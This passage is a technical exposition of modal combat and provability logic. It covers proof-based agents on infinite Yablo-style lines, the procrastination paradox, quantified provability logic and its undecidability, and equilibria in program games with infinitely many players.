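1. Suppose that PA proves that some agent x cooperates.
2. By agent x's rule, PA then proves that no later agent provably cooperates. In particular, PA proves that agent x+1 does not provably cooperate.
3. PA also proves that agent x+1 cooperates, because every agent after x+1 is also after x.
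4. Since □φ implies □□φ, PA proves that agent x+1 provably cooperates.
5. Lines 2 and 4 give PA a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, no agent provably cooperates. Every agent's condition then holds, and they all cooperate.
6. Conversely, if any agent cooperates, there is a sentence that PA does not prove. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so PA is consistent.

PA therefore proves that each agent on the Gödel line cooperates exactly when PA is consistent. PA is consistent, so they do cooperate, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA can't prove this, though PA+1 can. A similar argument shows that each agent on the Jeroslow line defects exactly when PA is consistent. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so agents on the Gödel line would defect and those on the Jeroslow line would cooperate.

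A consistent theory can still make false predictions about these agents. Let T be PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, so is T, since otherwise PA would prove its own consistency. But T proves that T is inconsistent. If the agents on a Jeroslow line search for proofs in T, they all defect, but T proves that they all cooperate. A FairBot that relied on T would therefore cooperate with a defector. Leach-Krouse assumes 1-consistency, which T lacks, to rule out such false predictions. If a 1-consistent theory proves, for each particular number, that it fails a computable test, then the theory does not prove that some number passes.

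Each line in the table acts like a single agent that refers to itself. Leach-Krouse suggests that this pattern may be general. Kramár's argument about the InfiniTeamBots explains it in these three cases. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that every agent on the line acts like the single agent, so the absence of loops makes no difference when the agents rely on proofs.

Proofs also settle Cheng's example in which exactly one agent defects. If each agent instead cooperates exactly when PA proves that at least one specific other agent defects, Cheng shows that PA can neither prove nor refute that a given agent cooperates. If PA could prove that another agent defects, it could check that proof and so prove that the first agent cooperates, contradicting this result. No such proof exists, so every agent defects, which the original rule did not allow.

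### TailBot and EpimenidesBot

In level-by-level evaluation, PA cannot prove that an opponent cooperates if it defects at low levels, even if it cooperates at every level after that. Kramár considers an agent, TailBot, that would ignore the early levels and settle on cooperation exactly when its opponent does, where settling on cooperation means always cooperating from some level onwards. Kramár calls such an agent "the holy grail of modal combat" and argues that it cannot exist in general.

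If agents could use TailBot's condition, they could also use it in reverse. EpimenidesBot settles on defection if its opponent settles on cooperation, and otherwise settles on cooperation. A match between two copies of EpimenidesBot has no result. The copies must act alike at every level. If they settled on cooperation, each would have to settle on defection, and if they did anything else, each would have to settle on cooperation.

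Both copies would be following the rule if one settled on cooperation and the other on defection, but identical programs in identical positions must make the same choice. A match between TailBot and EpimenidesBot has no consistent outcome even without that restriction. If TailBot settles on cooperation, EpimenidesBot settles on defection, so TailBot should not have cooperated. If TailBot does not settle on cooperation, EpimenidesBot does, so TailBot should have too.

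Kramár briefly considers adding levels beyond all the finite ones, and expects the agents to compete for access to the higher levels. To respond to an opponent's final behaviour, an agent must settle after the opponent does, and two agents cannot each settle after the other. One could instead keep TailBot and forbid rules that reverse cooperation, such as EpimenidesBot's. But then two TailBots could settle on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and their rule would not determine which.

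### Waiting for someone else to act

In what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox, each agent leaves a button for a successor to press, so nobody presses it. The agents do not care when the button is pressed, so ideally each would press it if and only if no later agent will. This is Yablo's rule with "press" in place of "cooperate", so no outcome would exist if the agents perfectly foresaw one another's actions.

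If each agent presses the button unless PA proves that a later agent will, they all press. As on the Gödel line, each agent presses exactly when PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove that any of them does. An agent therefore cannot justify waiting and has to press. Fallenstein and Soares accordingly describe a standard theory's inability to prove that its own proofs can be trusted as its way of solving the paradox.

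The trouble starts when the agents' theory has an axiom stating that whatever it proves is true. In Fallenstein and Soares's formal version, pressing is worth 1 and waiting is worth whatever the next agent achieves. An agent presses unless it has a proof that waiting is at least as good. It can construct one as follows:

1. The next agent will either press or have a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing.
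2. By the axiom, such a proof would be correct. Either way, the next agent achieves 1.
3. Waiting is therefore worth 1, which is as good as pressing.

Every agent has this proof, so they all wait. This is an objection to any infinite group whose members rely on later members, because each agent can pass its own check while the group fails. If nobody presses, every agent achieves 0, but the equation "waiting is worth what the next agent achieves" holds both when every agent achieves 0 and when every agent achieves 1. These are the least and greatest solutions of the agents' equations, and checking one step at a time does not show which one is correct.

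Fallenstein and Soares point out that the informal argument only requires enough trust in one's successor, so the problem may not come from the axiom that makes the theory inconsistent. They report that a system by Christiano and colleagues, which replaces proofs with probabilities, has almost the same problem. Reflective oracles do too, because if a search for an agent who presses never ends, the oracle may treat it as having succeeded.

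One way to avoid the paradox is to require the series of agents to end. The last agent then has nobody to wait for and presses the button, so the others were right to wait. The earlier remedy of giving each successor a weaker theory makes the series end. *Vingean Reflection*, an overview of how agents might trust their successors, identifies the paradox in Marcello's Waterfall, a scheme in which an agent trusts its future self. A modified version called the Consistency Waterfall avoids it, as does parametric polymorphism, which relies on an agent and its successor acting at different times.

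Another remedy is to discount later success. Suppose that waiting is worth only 0.9 times what the next agent achieves. If nobody presses, the values must either all be 0 or grow without limit along the line. No value can exceed 1, so they are all 0, which rules out the false solution. Discounting has a further use in Fallenstein and Soares's own proposal. It puts a small, known limit on the total payoff from all sufficiently late steps, so an agent can compare plans by checking finite stretches of time. However, the agents can no longer have a goal whose timing does not matter.

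A more dismissive reply is that no real agent has infinitely many successors. This works if the agents know a latest possible time for pressing the button, but not if the series is finite and they reason as if it were endless. If someone unexpectedly switches off the machine after a thousand steps, each of the thousand agents will have waited for the same reason as in the infinite case. Agents that allowed for being switched off would have a reason to press early, but this is another way of penalizing delay.

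### Existence and uniqueness in the four approaches

| Approach | Does an outcome exist? | Is it the only one? | What the approach gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof search | yes, for finite groups of modal agents and for infinite families that one fully modalized formula describes | yes | direct responses to what others do |
| Coinduction without a delay | yes, if more cooperation by others never makes an agent stop cooperating | often not | a way to choose between solutions |
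| Coinduction with a delay | a solution always exists, but it may never settle on an action | yes | immediate responses |
| Simulation | yes, if all the runs are certain to end | yes | responses to infinitely many agents, and some protection against defectors |
| Reflective oracle | yes | often not | control over which outcome occurs |

Proof search gives Yablo's line an outcome by having each agent check what can be proved about the later agents instead of what they do. Every agent on the Gödel line cooperates because there is no proof that the later ones do, even though they all do. The finite uniqueness theorem and its infinite counterpart depend on this change.

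Coinduction without a delay does not remove Yablo's contradiction. With a delay, each agent cooperates at a given step exactly when all agents later in the sequence defected at the previous step, and all agents are treated as having cooperated before the first step. The only solution is that all agents defect at the first step, cooperate at the second, and continue alternating forever. This describes their behaviour completely but gives no final action.

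If the agents simulate one another, none of them can finish checking all the later ones. Each agent can instead cooperate outright with probability ε, and otherwise simulate one randomly chosen later agent and do the opposite. If ε is the same for all agents, each cooperates with probability c = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − c), which is about 53% for ε = 0.1. This outcome is unique, but each agent responds to only one later agent instead of all of them.

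With a reflective oracle, each agent can ask whether a program that searches for a later cooperator succeeds with probability greater than 1/2, and defect if the answer is "yes". All the agents can then consistently defect, because the oracle may treat an endless search as successful. If the oracle gives an endless search a probability of exactly 1/2, it may answer either way. It can then answer "no" to any one agent, which cooperates, and "yes" to all the others, which defect. The oracle therefore always provides an outcome, but the same programs can produce infinitely many different ones.

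## Agents that make claims about the whole population

In an infinite population, "everyone cooperates" needs a quantifier, written ∀u ("for all u"), and the order of ∀u and □ then matters. Let C(u) mean "agent u cooperates". An agent can demand a single proof about everyone or separate proofs about each agent:

| Demand | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A single proof | □∀u C(u) | PA proves that everyone cooperates |
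| Separate proofs | ∀u □C(u) | for each agent, PA proves that this agent cooperates |

In a finite group the two demands are equivalent, because PA can join finitely many proofs into one. In an infinite population, separate proofs may exist without a single proof that covers everyone, as in the earlier chain whose members check for contradictions in PA. A single proof always yields the separate ones, and logicians call this step the converse Barcan formula. The reverse step, which can fail, is called the Barcan formula (*Strictly Positive Fragments of the Provability Logic of Heyting Arithmetic*, 2023).

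The claim that no one can exploit a given agent is also a claim about everyone. Barasz and colleagues describe an agent that demands a proof of this claim, and it would reject even FairBot. For any k, an opponent can cooperate at the first k levels and defect from level k onwards. At level k, FairBot still cooperates with this opponent, because the opponent cooperated at all earlier levels. PA+k therefore cannot prove that FairBot is safe from it. PA+(k+1) can, but it cannot do so for the opponent that starts defecting one level later. So no theory PA+k proves that FairBot is safe from everyone. DefectBot passes the test because it never cooperates and so cannot be exploited.

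### A rule with no explicit solution

For finite groups, the fixed point theorem turns each agent's rule into a formula that no longer mentions the agent's own action. Franco Montagna proved in 1984 that this fails in QGL, the logic that adds quantifiers to GL in the most direct way. Iwata and Kurahashi (2019), in *Fixed-point properties for predicate modal logics*, give Montagna's counterexample as

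p ↔ ∀u ∃v □(p → P(u, v)),

where ∃v means "there is a v". The literature on these formulas does not discuss agents, but one can read p as "this agent cooperates" and P(u, v) as "v cooperates with u". The agent then cooperates exactly when, for every agent u, there is some v such that PA proves "if this agent cooperates, v cooperates with u".

Craig Smoryński later found a simpler counterexample, p ↔ ∀u □(p → P(u)). Here the agent cooperates exactly when, for each member u of a population, PA proves that u cooperates if the agent does.

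Smoryński's proof uses a Kripke model with levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. Level n contains only the members numbered n and above, and all of them except member n+1 cooperate there. As before, □φ is true at a level exactly when φ is true at all earlier levels.

1. At level 0 there are no earlier levels, so every box is true and the agent cooperates.
2. At level 1, the population includes member 1, who defected at level 0 while the agent cooperated. The agent's condition fails, so it defects.
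3. At level 2, member 1 is gone. Member 2 defected at level 1, but so did the agent, so "if this agent cooperates, member 2 cooperates" was true there. The agent cooperates.
4. In general, the only defection that matters at level n is member n's at level n − 1. The agent therefore always does the opposite of what it did at the previous level.

The agent cooperates at even levels and defects at odd ones. A box alone cannot single out the previous level, but here the agent can use the population to do so.

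No formula built from P without p alternates like this. At level n, members n+2 and above have cooperated at every level so far, so no formula distinguishes between them. Evaluating a quantifier then only requires checking three members: n, n+1 and one of the rest. Building up a formula piece by piece shows that each piece, and therefore the whole formula, eventually keeps the same truth value at all higher levels.

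### A solution exists, but no general formula for it

PA still contains a solution. For any arithmetical formula P, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ for which PA proves ψ ↔ ∀u □(ψ → P(u)). The solution is also unique, by the same argument from Löb's theorem as for finite groups. But no single formula built from P, □, quantifiers and connectives gives the solution for every P.

The solution is simple for some populations. If PA proves that every member cooperates, the agent cooperates. If one member is a DefectBot and PA proves that all the others cooperate, the agent's rule reduces to "cooperate exactly when PA proves that this agent defects", so the agent defects.

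Iwata and Kurahashi also show how to find a formula that works up to any chosen level. Start with A₀ = ⊤ and repeatedly substitute the latest formula for p on the right-hand side of the rule. This gives A₁ = ∀u □P(u), then A₂ = ∀u □(A₁ → P(u)), and so on. In Smoryński's model, the formulas predict these actions:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's rule | C | D | C | D | C |
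| A₀ | C | C | C | C | C |
| A₁ | C | D | D | D | D |
| A₂ | C | D | C | C | C |
| A₃ | C | D | C | D | D |

Each formula is correct for one more level than the one before. The substitutions never end here, whereas two were enough for the rule A ↔ ¬□A.

Iwata and Kurahashi ask whether explicit solutions exist in various kinds of Kripke frames. In the table, the height of a world is the length of the longest chain of worlds visible from it.

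| Frames | One formula for all such frames? | A formula for each frame? |
|---|---|---|
| finitely many worlds, each with finitely many members | no | yes |
| finitely many worlds, any number of members | no | yes |
| a common limit on the height of all worlds | no | yes |
| every world has finite height, with no common limit | no | no |
| no endless chains of worlds | no | no |

The fixed point theorem also fails in NQGL, a stronger logic than QGL. NQGL accepts a formula if, for every n, it follows from the assumption that there are at most n+1 levels. The theorem holds if one fixes n in advance and adds that assumption, written □ⁿ⁺¹⊥, as an axiom.

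In 1990, Artemov and Giorgi Japaridze proved that if a formula fails in a finite model of this kind, some arithmetical reading of it is unprovable in PA. Together with the first row of the table, this means that no general formula for Smoryński's rule works for PA either.

The problem disappears if the agent demands a single proof about all members. The rule p ↔ □∀u(p → P(u)) has the explicit solution □∀u P(u), by Löb's theorem. Iwata and Kurahashi find explicit solutions for all rules that combine boxed formulas using "and", "or" and "there is", and for combinations of such rules using "not" and the other connectives. An agent may therefore ask whether PA proves something about everyone, or whether there is some member about whom PA proves something. The problem can arise when the agent asks whether there is a separate proof for each member. Iwata and Kurahashi leave open whether any rule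 outside their class has an explicit solution.

### Vardanyan's theorem

GL contains exactly the propositional principles about provability that PA can always prove, and an algorithm can decide whether a formula is in GL. The quantified provability logic of PA is the corresponding set for formulas with quantifiers. A formula belongs to it if PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the formula's predicates with arithmetical formulas. For agents, the formulas in this set are the principles that hold for every population.

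Valery Vardanyan proved that this set is Π⁰₂-complete. A set is Π⁰₂ if membership can be stated in the form "for every x there is a y such that a given check succeeds". Here, x is a way of replacing the predicates and y is a PA proof. "Complete" means that this set is as hard as any set of that form. No algorithm can decide membership or even list exactly its members, so no computer-checkable system of axioms and rules generates exactly these principles.

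Kurahashi (2021), in *On inclusions between quantified provability logics*, describes the lemma behind the proof, which is due to Artemov:

1. Choose predicates to stand for zero, successor, addition, multiplication, "less than" and equality in an unknown number system.
2. Write a modal sentence requiring that PA prove every true statement of the form "these numbers stand in this relation", and refute every false one. Add some basic laws of arithmetic.
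3. If PA is consistent, a proof search can then compute the relations. By a theorem of Stanley Tennenbaum, only the standard number system has computable addition and multiplication. The same reasoning, carried out inside PA, shows that the unknown system matches PA's own numbers.
4. Modal formulas about the unknown system can therefore express any arithmetical sentence.

Albert Visser and Maartje de Jonge deduced that for every arithmetical sentence φ, there is a modal formula that is always provable exactly when PA+1 proves φ. An algorithm for deciding general principles about populations would therefore decide what PA+1 proves, which is impossible.

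Simplifying the language does not help much, because Vardanyan's theorem holds even with one predicate, such as "agent u cooperates", and no nested boxes. Visser and de Jonge extended the theorem to a wide range of other theories. The principles also depend on the theory the agents use. Kurahashi reports Montagna's finding that some formula is always provable in PA but not in Bernays–Gödel set theory, even though both theories have the same propositional provability logic, GL.

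The theorem rules out a general method, like level-by-level evaluation, that would work for every population. An agent can still search for a PA proof about a particular population, because an algorithm can list PA's theorems. *Reasoning in Large Games with Unboundedly Many Players* (2021) reports a similar contrast for games in which payoffs depend on what fraction of the players choose each action. The paper's propositional logic is decidable, but adding quantification over players makes it undecidable.

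Artemov and Japaridze found a decision algorithm for formulas with only one variable. Smoryński's rule has only one variable, so undecidability does not explain why it lacks an explicit solution.

### A decidable fragment

de Almeida Borges and Joosten (2020), in *Quantified Reflection Calculus with one modality*, avoid Vardanyan's theorem by restricting the language. Their logic, QRC₁, has ⊤, predicates, "and", ∀ and ◇, where ◇φ means that PA does not refute φ. It has no "not", "or", "if", ∃ or □, so it cannot express the modal sentence in line 2 of Artemov's argument. Its theorems have the form "φ implies ψ".

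QRC₁ is decidable. *An Escape from Vardanyan's Theorem* (2021) shows that QRC₁ proves "φ implies ψ" exactly when PA proves this implication under every arithmetical reading. *A Sequent Calculus for the Quantified Reflection Calculus QRC1* (Nedeljković, 2026) shows that deciding whether QRC₁ proves a given implication is NP-complete.

Writing agents in QRC₁ requires choosing an action for the predicate to stand for and stating when each agent takes it. Let D(u) mean "agent u defects".

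| Agent | In QRC₁ |
|---|---|
| cooperates unless PA proves of some agent that it defects | cooperates when ∀u ◇C(u) |
| cooperates unless PA proves that someone defects | cooperates when ∀u C(u) is irrefutable: ◇∀u C(u) |
| FairBot | defects when ◇D(opponent) |
| cooperates exactly when PA proves of every agent that it cooperates | not expressible: needs □ or ∃ |
| cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates | not expressible: needs "not" |
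| PrudentBot | not expressible: needs proofs of both cooperation and defection |

The agents in the first two rows can act differently. Suppose agent 1 cooperates exactly when PA is consistent, and agent 2 exactly when PA is inconsistent. PA proves that one of them defects, but it does not prove which one if it proves only truths. The agent in the first row therefore cooperates and the agent in the second row defects. In QRC₁, ◇∀u C(u) implies ∀u ◇C(u), but not the other way round.

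A more serious limitation is that QRC₁ can describe how FairBot responds to other agents but not the outcome when it plays its own copy, because the rule is then circular. If D means that they defect, their rule is D ↔ ◇D. De Almeida Borges and Joosten prove that no formula φ of QRC₁ implies ◇φ, so no formula of QRC₁ solves this rule. The solution is ⊥, since the two agents cooperate, and QRC₁ cannot express ⊥. The same is true of every QRC₁ rule in which an agent's action depends on itself inside a ◇, because such a rule implies D → ◇D, and D is then false by Löb's theorem.

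### Everyone knows

Another way to avoid quantifiers is to add an operator for the whole group. Halpern and Shore (2018) do this for knowledge instead of proof in *Reasoning About Common Knowledge with Infinitely Many Agents*. They point out that the number of software agents on the web has no fixed upper limit, so an infinite set is often the easiest way to model them. Their language has formulas for "agent i knows φ", "everyone in group G knows φ" and "φ is common knowledge in G". Common knowledge means that everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on.

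For a finite group, "everyone knows φ" is a conjunction of statements about individual agents, and its laws follow from theirs. For an infinite group, some of these laws need axioms of their own. One such law is "if φ is false, everyone knows that not everyone knows φ":

1. Suppose φ is false. Knowledge implies truth, so no agent knows φ.
2. Each agent knows what it does not know, so each knows that it does not know φ.
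3. Each agent therefore knows that not everyone knows φ.
4. So everyone knows that not everyone knows φ.

Lines 1 to 3 work for groups of any size. Line 4 combines one conclusion for each agent, which no finite proof can do for infinitely many agents. The law is still true of infinite groups, so Halpern and Shore add it as an axiom. For a weaker kind of knowledge, where an agent can know something false, they have to add "everyone knows that if everyone knows φ, then φ". In both cases they also need an axiom saying that if everyone knows φ and everyone knows that φ implies ψ, then everyone knows ψ.

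Even with axioms for the group operator, "everyone knows φ" need not follow from "each agent knows φ". Halpern and Shore illustrate this with a deliberately nonstandard interpretation. It has a single state in which every agent counts as knowing everything, but "everyone knows φ" means only that φ is a theorem of their basic system. All the axioms of that system hold, yet for some φ, each agent knows φ while "everyone knows φ" is false. They prove that their axioms yield every formula that is valid under the intended interpretation, since no finite formula can list what infinitely many agents know.

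These logics remain decidable, provided one can answer certain questions about the groups, such as whether every member of one group belongs to at least one of several others. Reasoning about infinite groups is then no harder than reasoning about finite ones. However, the language has no variables for agents, so it cannot express "for every agent u, someone knows that u cooperates".

Common knowledge also does not determine what the agents do. By Halpern and Shore's coinductive proof rule, if φ implies that everyone knows both φ and ψ, then φ implies that ψ is common knowledge. Suppose each agent cooperates exactly when it is common knowledge that all of them cooperate. Universal cooperation and universal defection are both consistent with this policy, as on the copying line.

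### Infinitely long formulas

Mojtahedi, Pakhomov and Soldà (2026), in *Infinitary provability logic*, replace the quantifier with infinitely long conjunctions and disjunctions. Their axioms include a version of the Barcan formula, by which the conjunction of countably many claims is provable if each claim is. This is false for PA but true for the theories they study, whose proofs can also be infinitely long. They leave open whether these axioms yield every formula valid in frames without endless chains of worlds.

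One example has the same structure as the endless chain of FairBots. If, for every n, it is provable that agent n cooperates whenever agent n+1 provably cooperates, then agent 0 provably cooperates. The proof doesn't need an arithmetical formula that describes the whole chain.

The missing solution in Smoryński's model can also be written as an infinitely long formula, "the level is 0, or 2, or 4, and so on". Infinitely long proofs would change the outcome for the chain of agents that search for contradictions in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, such a proof can show, number by number, that none encodes a contradiction. Agents that accepted these proofs would all cooperate, as coinduction predicts, but no program could carry out the search.

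## Whether outcomes are stable when players choose their programs

Even if a group of programs has exactly one outcome, a player may do better by submitting a different program. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in a game with finitely many players who each have finitely many options, if players may choose at random. The theorem does not cover games with infinitely many players or infinitely many programs to choose from, and in both cases there may be no equilibrium.

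### Matching pennies between modal agents

In matching pennies, player 1 wants two coins to match and player 2 wants them to differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that there is no equilibrium when the players instead submit modal agents to choose for them, even if they pick those agents at random.

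Picking an agent at random does not hide it, because the other agent reads the code after the choice. Suppose player 2 tosses a coin between "always heads" and "always tails". Player 1 wins every time with an agent that plays heads if PA proves that the opponent plays heads, and otherwise plays tails. More complicated agents are harder to predict, but the same weakness remains:

1. Whatever its opponent does, a modal agent's action stops changing at some level, because its rule contains finitely many boxes.
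2. Let PerseveranceBot be the agent that, at each level, plays the side that would have beaten its opponent's action at the previous level. Once a modal opponent has settled, PerseveranceBot wins at every later level.
3. PerseveranceBot is not a modal agent, because it never settles if its opponent keeps switching. But for any finite set of modal opponents, there is a level by which all its matches have settled. A version that stops updating at that level acts the same way against all of them, and a modal formula can describe it. (The set has to include any third parties that the opponents' rules mention.)
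4. One modal agent can therefore beat every agent in a finite set.
5. There are only countably many modal agents. However a player randomises, some finite set of agents has a total probability above 99%, or above any other percentage short of 100%. The other player can beat all of these. In an equilibrium, both players would therefore have to win with certainty, which is impossible.

For example, let player 2's agent play heads if PA proves that player 1 plays tails, and otherwise play tails. PerseveranceBot, playing for player 1, starts with heads and then copies player 2's previous action:

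| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2's agent | heads | tails | tails |
| PerseveranceBot | heads | heads | tails |

Player 1 wins, and would also win with a version that stops updating at level 2. But player 2 could beat that version with an agent that plays heads up to level 2 and tails afterwards. Player 1 could then choose a version that updates for longer, and so on. As with TailBot and EpimenidesBot, each agent needs to settle after the other, and here a player can always find one that settles later.

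### Agents that can toss coins

An equilibrium exists if the agents themselves may randomise when they act. Both players can then submit an agent that ignores its opponent and plays each side with probability 1/2. The same method works for any game with finitely many players and actions, because the players can submit agents that play an equilibrium of the ordinary game. *Modal Combat* requires the payoffs and probabilities to be algebraic numbers (solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients) so that PA can settle every comparison between them.

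These agents do not use one another's code, but agents that do can often reach a better equilibrium. Suppose some combination of ordinary strategies would leave at least one agent better off than in the old equilibrium and none worse off. Each agent can play its part in that combination if PA proves that all the others play theirs, and otherwise play its strategy from the old equilibrium. By Löb's theorem, they all play their parts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the old equilibrium is mutual defection, this agent is FairBot.

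In an equilibrium, no player can gain by switching programs alone, but several players might gain by switching together. In one of the post's examples, three pirates each propose a division of ten coins, and a division takes effect if two of them propose it. Whatever programs the pirates submit, two of them can gain by switching together and taking the third one's share, even if the programs can read each other's code.

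Some equilibria also require an endless supply of agents. *Modal Combat* considers a Prisoner's Dilemma in which exploiting a cooperator pays more than twice as much as mutual cooperation. If exploitation paid 6 to one player and 0 to the other, and mutual cooperation paid 2 each, both players would prefer to let a fair coin decide who exploits whom, since each would then expect 3. They can do this without a shared coin if player 1 randomly picks an agent whose actions at early levels encode the result, and player 2's agent reads the result from those actions.

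A player whose agent sometimes accepts exploitation has a reason to replace it. The post constructs an equilibrium in which players keep using such agents, but proves that if the agents' ranks have an upper limit, no equilibrium gives either player more than mutual cooperation would. Suppose that player 1's most complex agent exploits an agent Y that player 2 sometimes uses. Player 2 can replace Y with a more complex agent that recognises the exploiter, defects against it and otherwise acts almost exactly like Y. To prevent this, both players have to use agents of ever higher rank, with ever smaller probabilities. The post leaves open whether every game of this kind has an equilibrium for which no other combination of agents would be better for everyone.

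### Why there is no best modal agent

In an equilibrium, each program only has to be a best reply to the programs the other players submit. A player who does not know the opponent might want a program that does well against every possible opponent. Barasz and colleagues report several obstacles to defining a best modal agent, and compare them to earlier impossibility results by Anderlini and Canning about Turing machines that read one another's code.

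One obstacle is TrollBot, which cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. With the payoffs used earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma, several agents score as follows:

| Agent | Payoff against DefectBot | Payoff against TrollBot |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 0 | 3 |
| FairBot or PrudentBot | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates exactly when PA proves that the opponent defects against CooperateBot | 0 | 5 |

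To get a payoff of 1 against DefectBot, an agent has to defect. PA then does not prove that the agent cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against the agent, which gets at most 1. So no agent can get the best possible payoff against both.

One could dismiss TrollBot as an opponent that rewards foolish behaviour. It is harder to dismiss WaitFairBot, which defects at all levels below some number K. From level K onwards, it cooperates exactly when its opponent has cooperated at every earlier level from K on. All it wants is cooperation, but it starts late. As mentioned earlier, no modal agent that defects against DefectBot reaches mutual cooperation with every WaitFairBot. The proof is short:

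1. Against DefectBot, the agent's action settles on defection at some level. Choose K above that level.
2. Below level K, WaitFairBot is indistinguishable from DefectBot, so at level K the agent still defects.
3. WaitFairBot cooperates at level K, but the agent's defection there makes it defect at every later level.

A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+K cooperates with this WaitFairBot, but not with the WaitFairBot that starts one level later. CooperateBot cooperates with all of them, but DefectBot exploits it. The Prisoner's Dilemma still has equilibria, such as a pair of FairBots, so the absence of a best agent does not by itself make a group unstable.

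### Peleg's game

A game with infinitely many players can lack an equilibrium even if each player has only two options. *An Introduction to Mean Field Games using probabilistic methods* (Vasiliadis, 2019) describes an example that Peleg published in 1969. Players 1, 2, 3 and so on each choose 0 or 1. A player who chooses 0 always gets 0. A player who chooses 1 gets 1 if finitely many players choose 1, and −1 if infinitely many do.

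There is no equilibrium in which every player makes a definite choice. If finitely many players play 1, any player playing 0 would gain by switching to 1, because the number playing 1 would still be finite. If infinitely many play 1, each of them would gain by switching to 0.

Randomising independently does not help, because of Kolmogorov's zero–one law. The law says that if no finite number of independent choices can affect whether an event happens, its probability is either 0 or 1. "Infinitely many players play 1" is such an event:

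1. If its probability is 0, playing 1 pays 1, so in an equilibrium everyone plays 1 with certainty. Then infinitely many do, which is a contradiction.
2. If its probability is 1, playing 1 pays −1, so everyone plays 0 with certainty. Then nobody plays 1, which is also a contradiction.

*Equilibria in Repeated Games with Countably Many Players and Tail-Measurable Payoffs* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2021) gives this argument for a related game by Voorneveld, in which everyone wants to be in the minority. Peleg's game is less unstable than Voorneveld's. If every player plays 1 with probability 0.01, then infinitely many do so with certainty, and each player expects −0.01. Switching to 0 gains only 0.01, so this is an approximate equilibrium. In the minority game, some player can always gain a substantial amount, because if one side is going to be in the minority, nearly everyone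 has to choose it, which makes it the majority.

The problem does not appear in finite versions of Peleg's game, even large ones. With a million players, the number playing 1 is always finite, so everyone plays 1 and gets 1.

### Peleg's game with readable code

Peleg's game gains an equilibrium when players can read one another's code. The literature cited here does not consider this version, so the derivation below is ours. Suppose every player submits the same template, with their own number as j: "I am player j. If players 1 to j − 1 all run this template with their own numbers, play 0. Otherwise play 1."

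1. If everyone submits the template, nobody finds a different program, so everyone plays 0 and gets 0.
2. Suppose that player i alone submits something else. Every later player finds it and plays 1, so infinitely many players play 1.
3. Player i now gets −1 by playing 1 and 0 by playing 0. Neither is an improvement.

This is therefore a program equilibrium. Each program reads only finitely many others and so always halts, unlike a CliqueBot in an infinite population.

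There are infinitely many equilibria of this kind, one for each finite set of players. The template is changed so that, as long as nobody has deviated, members of the set play 1 and everyone else plays 0. The members cannot gain by deviating because they already get 1, the highest possible payoff, and the others still cannot gain by the argument above.

No equilibrium without randomisation can have infinitely many players playing 1, because each of them would gain by submitting a program that always plays 0. The outcomes of these equilibria are exactly those in which a finite set of players plays 1. None is best, since adding any other player to the set benefits that player and harms nobody. The rules of the game give no reason to choose one set over another.

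Even less reading is enough. In the list 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, every number appears infinitely often, so if player j checks only the player named in the jth place, every deviator still has infinitely many readers. But if a change in one player's code could affect only finitely many other players' actions, there would again be no equilibrium without randomisation. Whenever finitely many players played 1, someone playing 0 could switch to 1 and the number playing 1 would stay finite.

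When players compare the text of programs, one extra blank space in a player's code makes infinitely many others play 1 and get −1. The players can avoid this by running programs instead. Player 1 plays 0, and each later player runs the previous player's program and copies its action. Every chain of runs ends at player 1, unlike in the earlier example of players copying along a line. If player i switches to "always play 1", every later player also plays 1, and player i gets −1. If player i switches to a differently written program that still plays 0, no one is affected.

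Even a deviator who randomises gains nothing if each run uses fresh random numbers. If player i plays 1 with some positive probability, infinitely many later players will draw a 1 in their own runs and play it. This version requires every permitted program to halt, because otherwise player i could run a later player's program and start an endless loop.

In all these versions, carrying out the threat requires infinitely many players to accept −1 instead of the 0 they could have had, just to deny a deviator a payoff of 1. The threat works because the players have already committed to their programs.

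### When each player would rather a later one stopped

Players who cannot commit in advance may have no stable plan. *On the existence of weak subgame perfect equilibria* (Bruyère, Le Roux and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which players 0, 1, 2 and so on take turns, each choosing once whether to stop the game or pass. If a player stops, that player and all later ones get 1, and the earlier players get 2. If nobody stops, everyone gets 0.

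This game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, because no plan is stable at every turn:

1. Suppose that from some turn onwards, nobody would stop. The player at that turn gets 0 by passing and 1 by stopping, so passing is a mistake.
2. However far the game has gone, some later player would therefore stop.
3. Take any player who would stop. By passing, this player would leave it to a later one and get 2 instead of 1, so stopping is also a mistake.

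A player should stop exactly when no later player would, which is Yablo's rule with "stop" in place of "cooperate". Bruyère and colleagues prove that every game with finitely many possible outcomes has a plan from which nobody gains by changing finitely many choices. Their theorem does not cover this game, which has infinitely many outcomes, one for each player who might stop and one for endless passing.

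Ordinary equilibria exist. In one, player 0 stops because everyone else plans to pass forever, although player 1 would not want to follow that plan if player 0 passed. Players who can read each other's code can commit to the plan by running an agreed program that stops if all earlier players run it too, and otherwise passes. If player 0 submits a program that passes, every later player also passes, and player 0 gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by stopping.

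Proof search produces an outcome here, but the outcome is not stable. If each agent stops unless PA proves that a later agent would stop, then every agent would stop, as on the Gödel line. Player 0 stops first and gets 1. But player 0 would get 2 by submitting a program that always passes, because player 1's agent looks only at later agents and would still stop.

### Equilibria when the game repeats forever

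Repeating a game can restore an equilibrium even when players can't read each other's code. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues consider repeated games with countably many players, who each have finitely many actions and see everything that happened in earlier rounds. They prove that if the payoffs are bounded and tail-measurable, then for any positive amount, however small, there is an approximate equilibrium in which no player can gain more than that amount by deviating. Apart from a technical condition, tail-measurable means that changing what happens in any finite number of rounds leaves the payoffs the same. The long-run average of per-round payoffs has this property, but a discounted sum does not.

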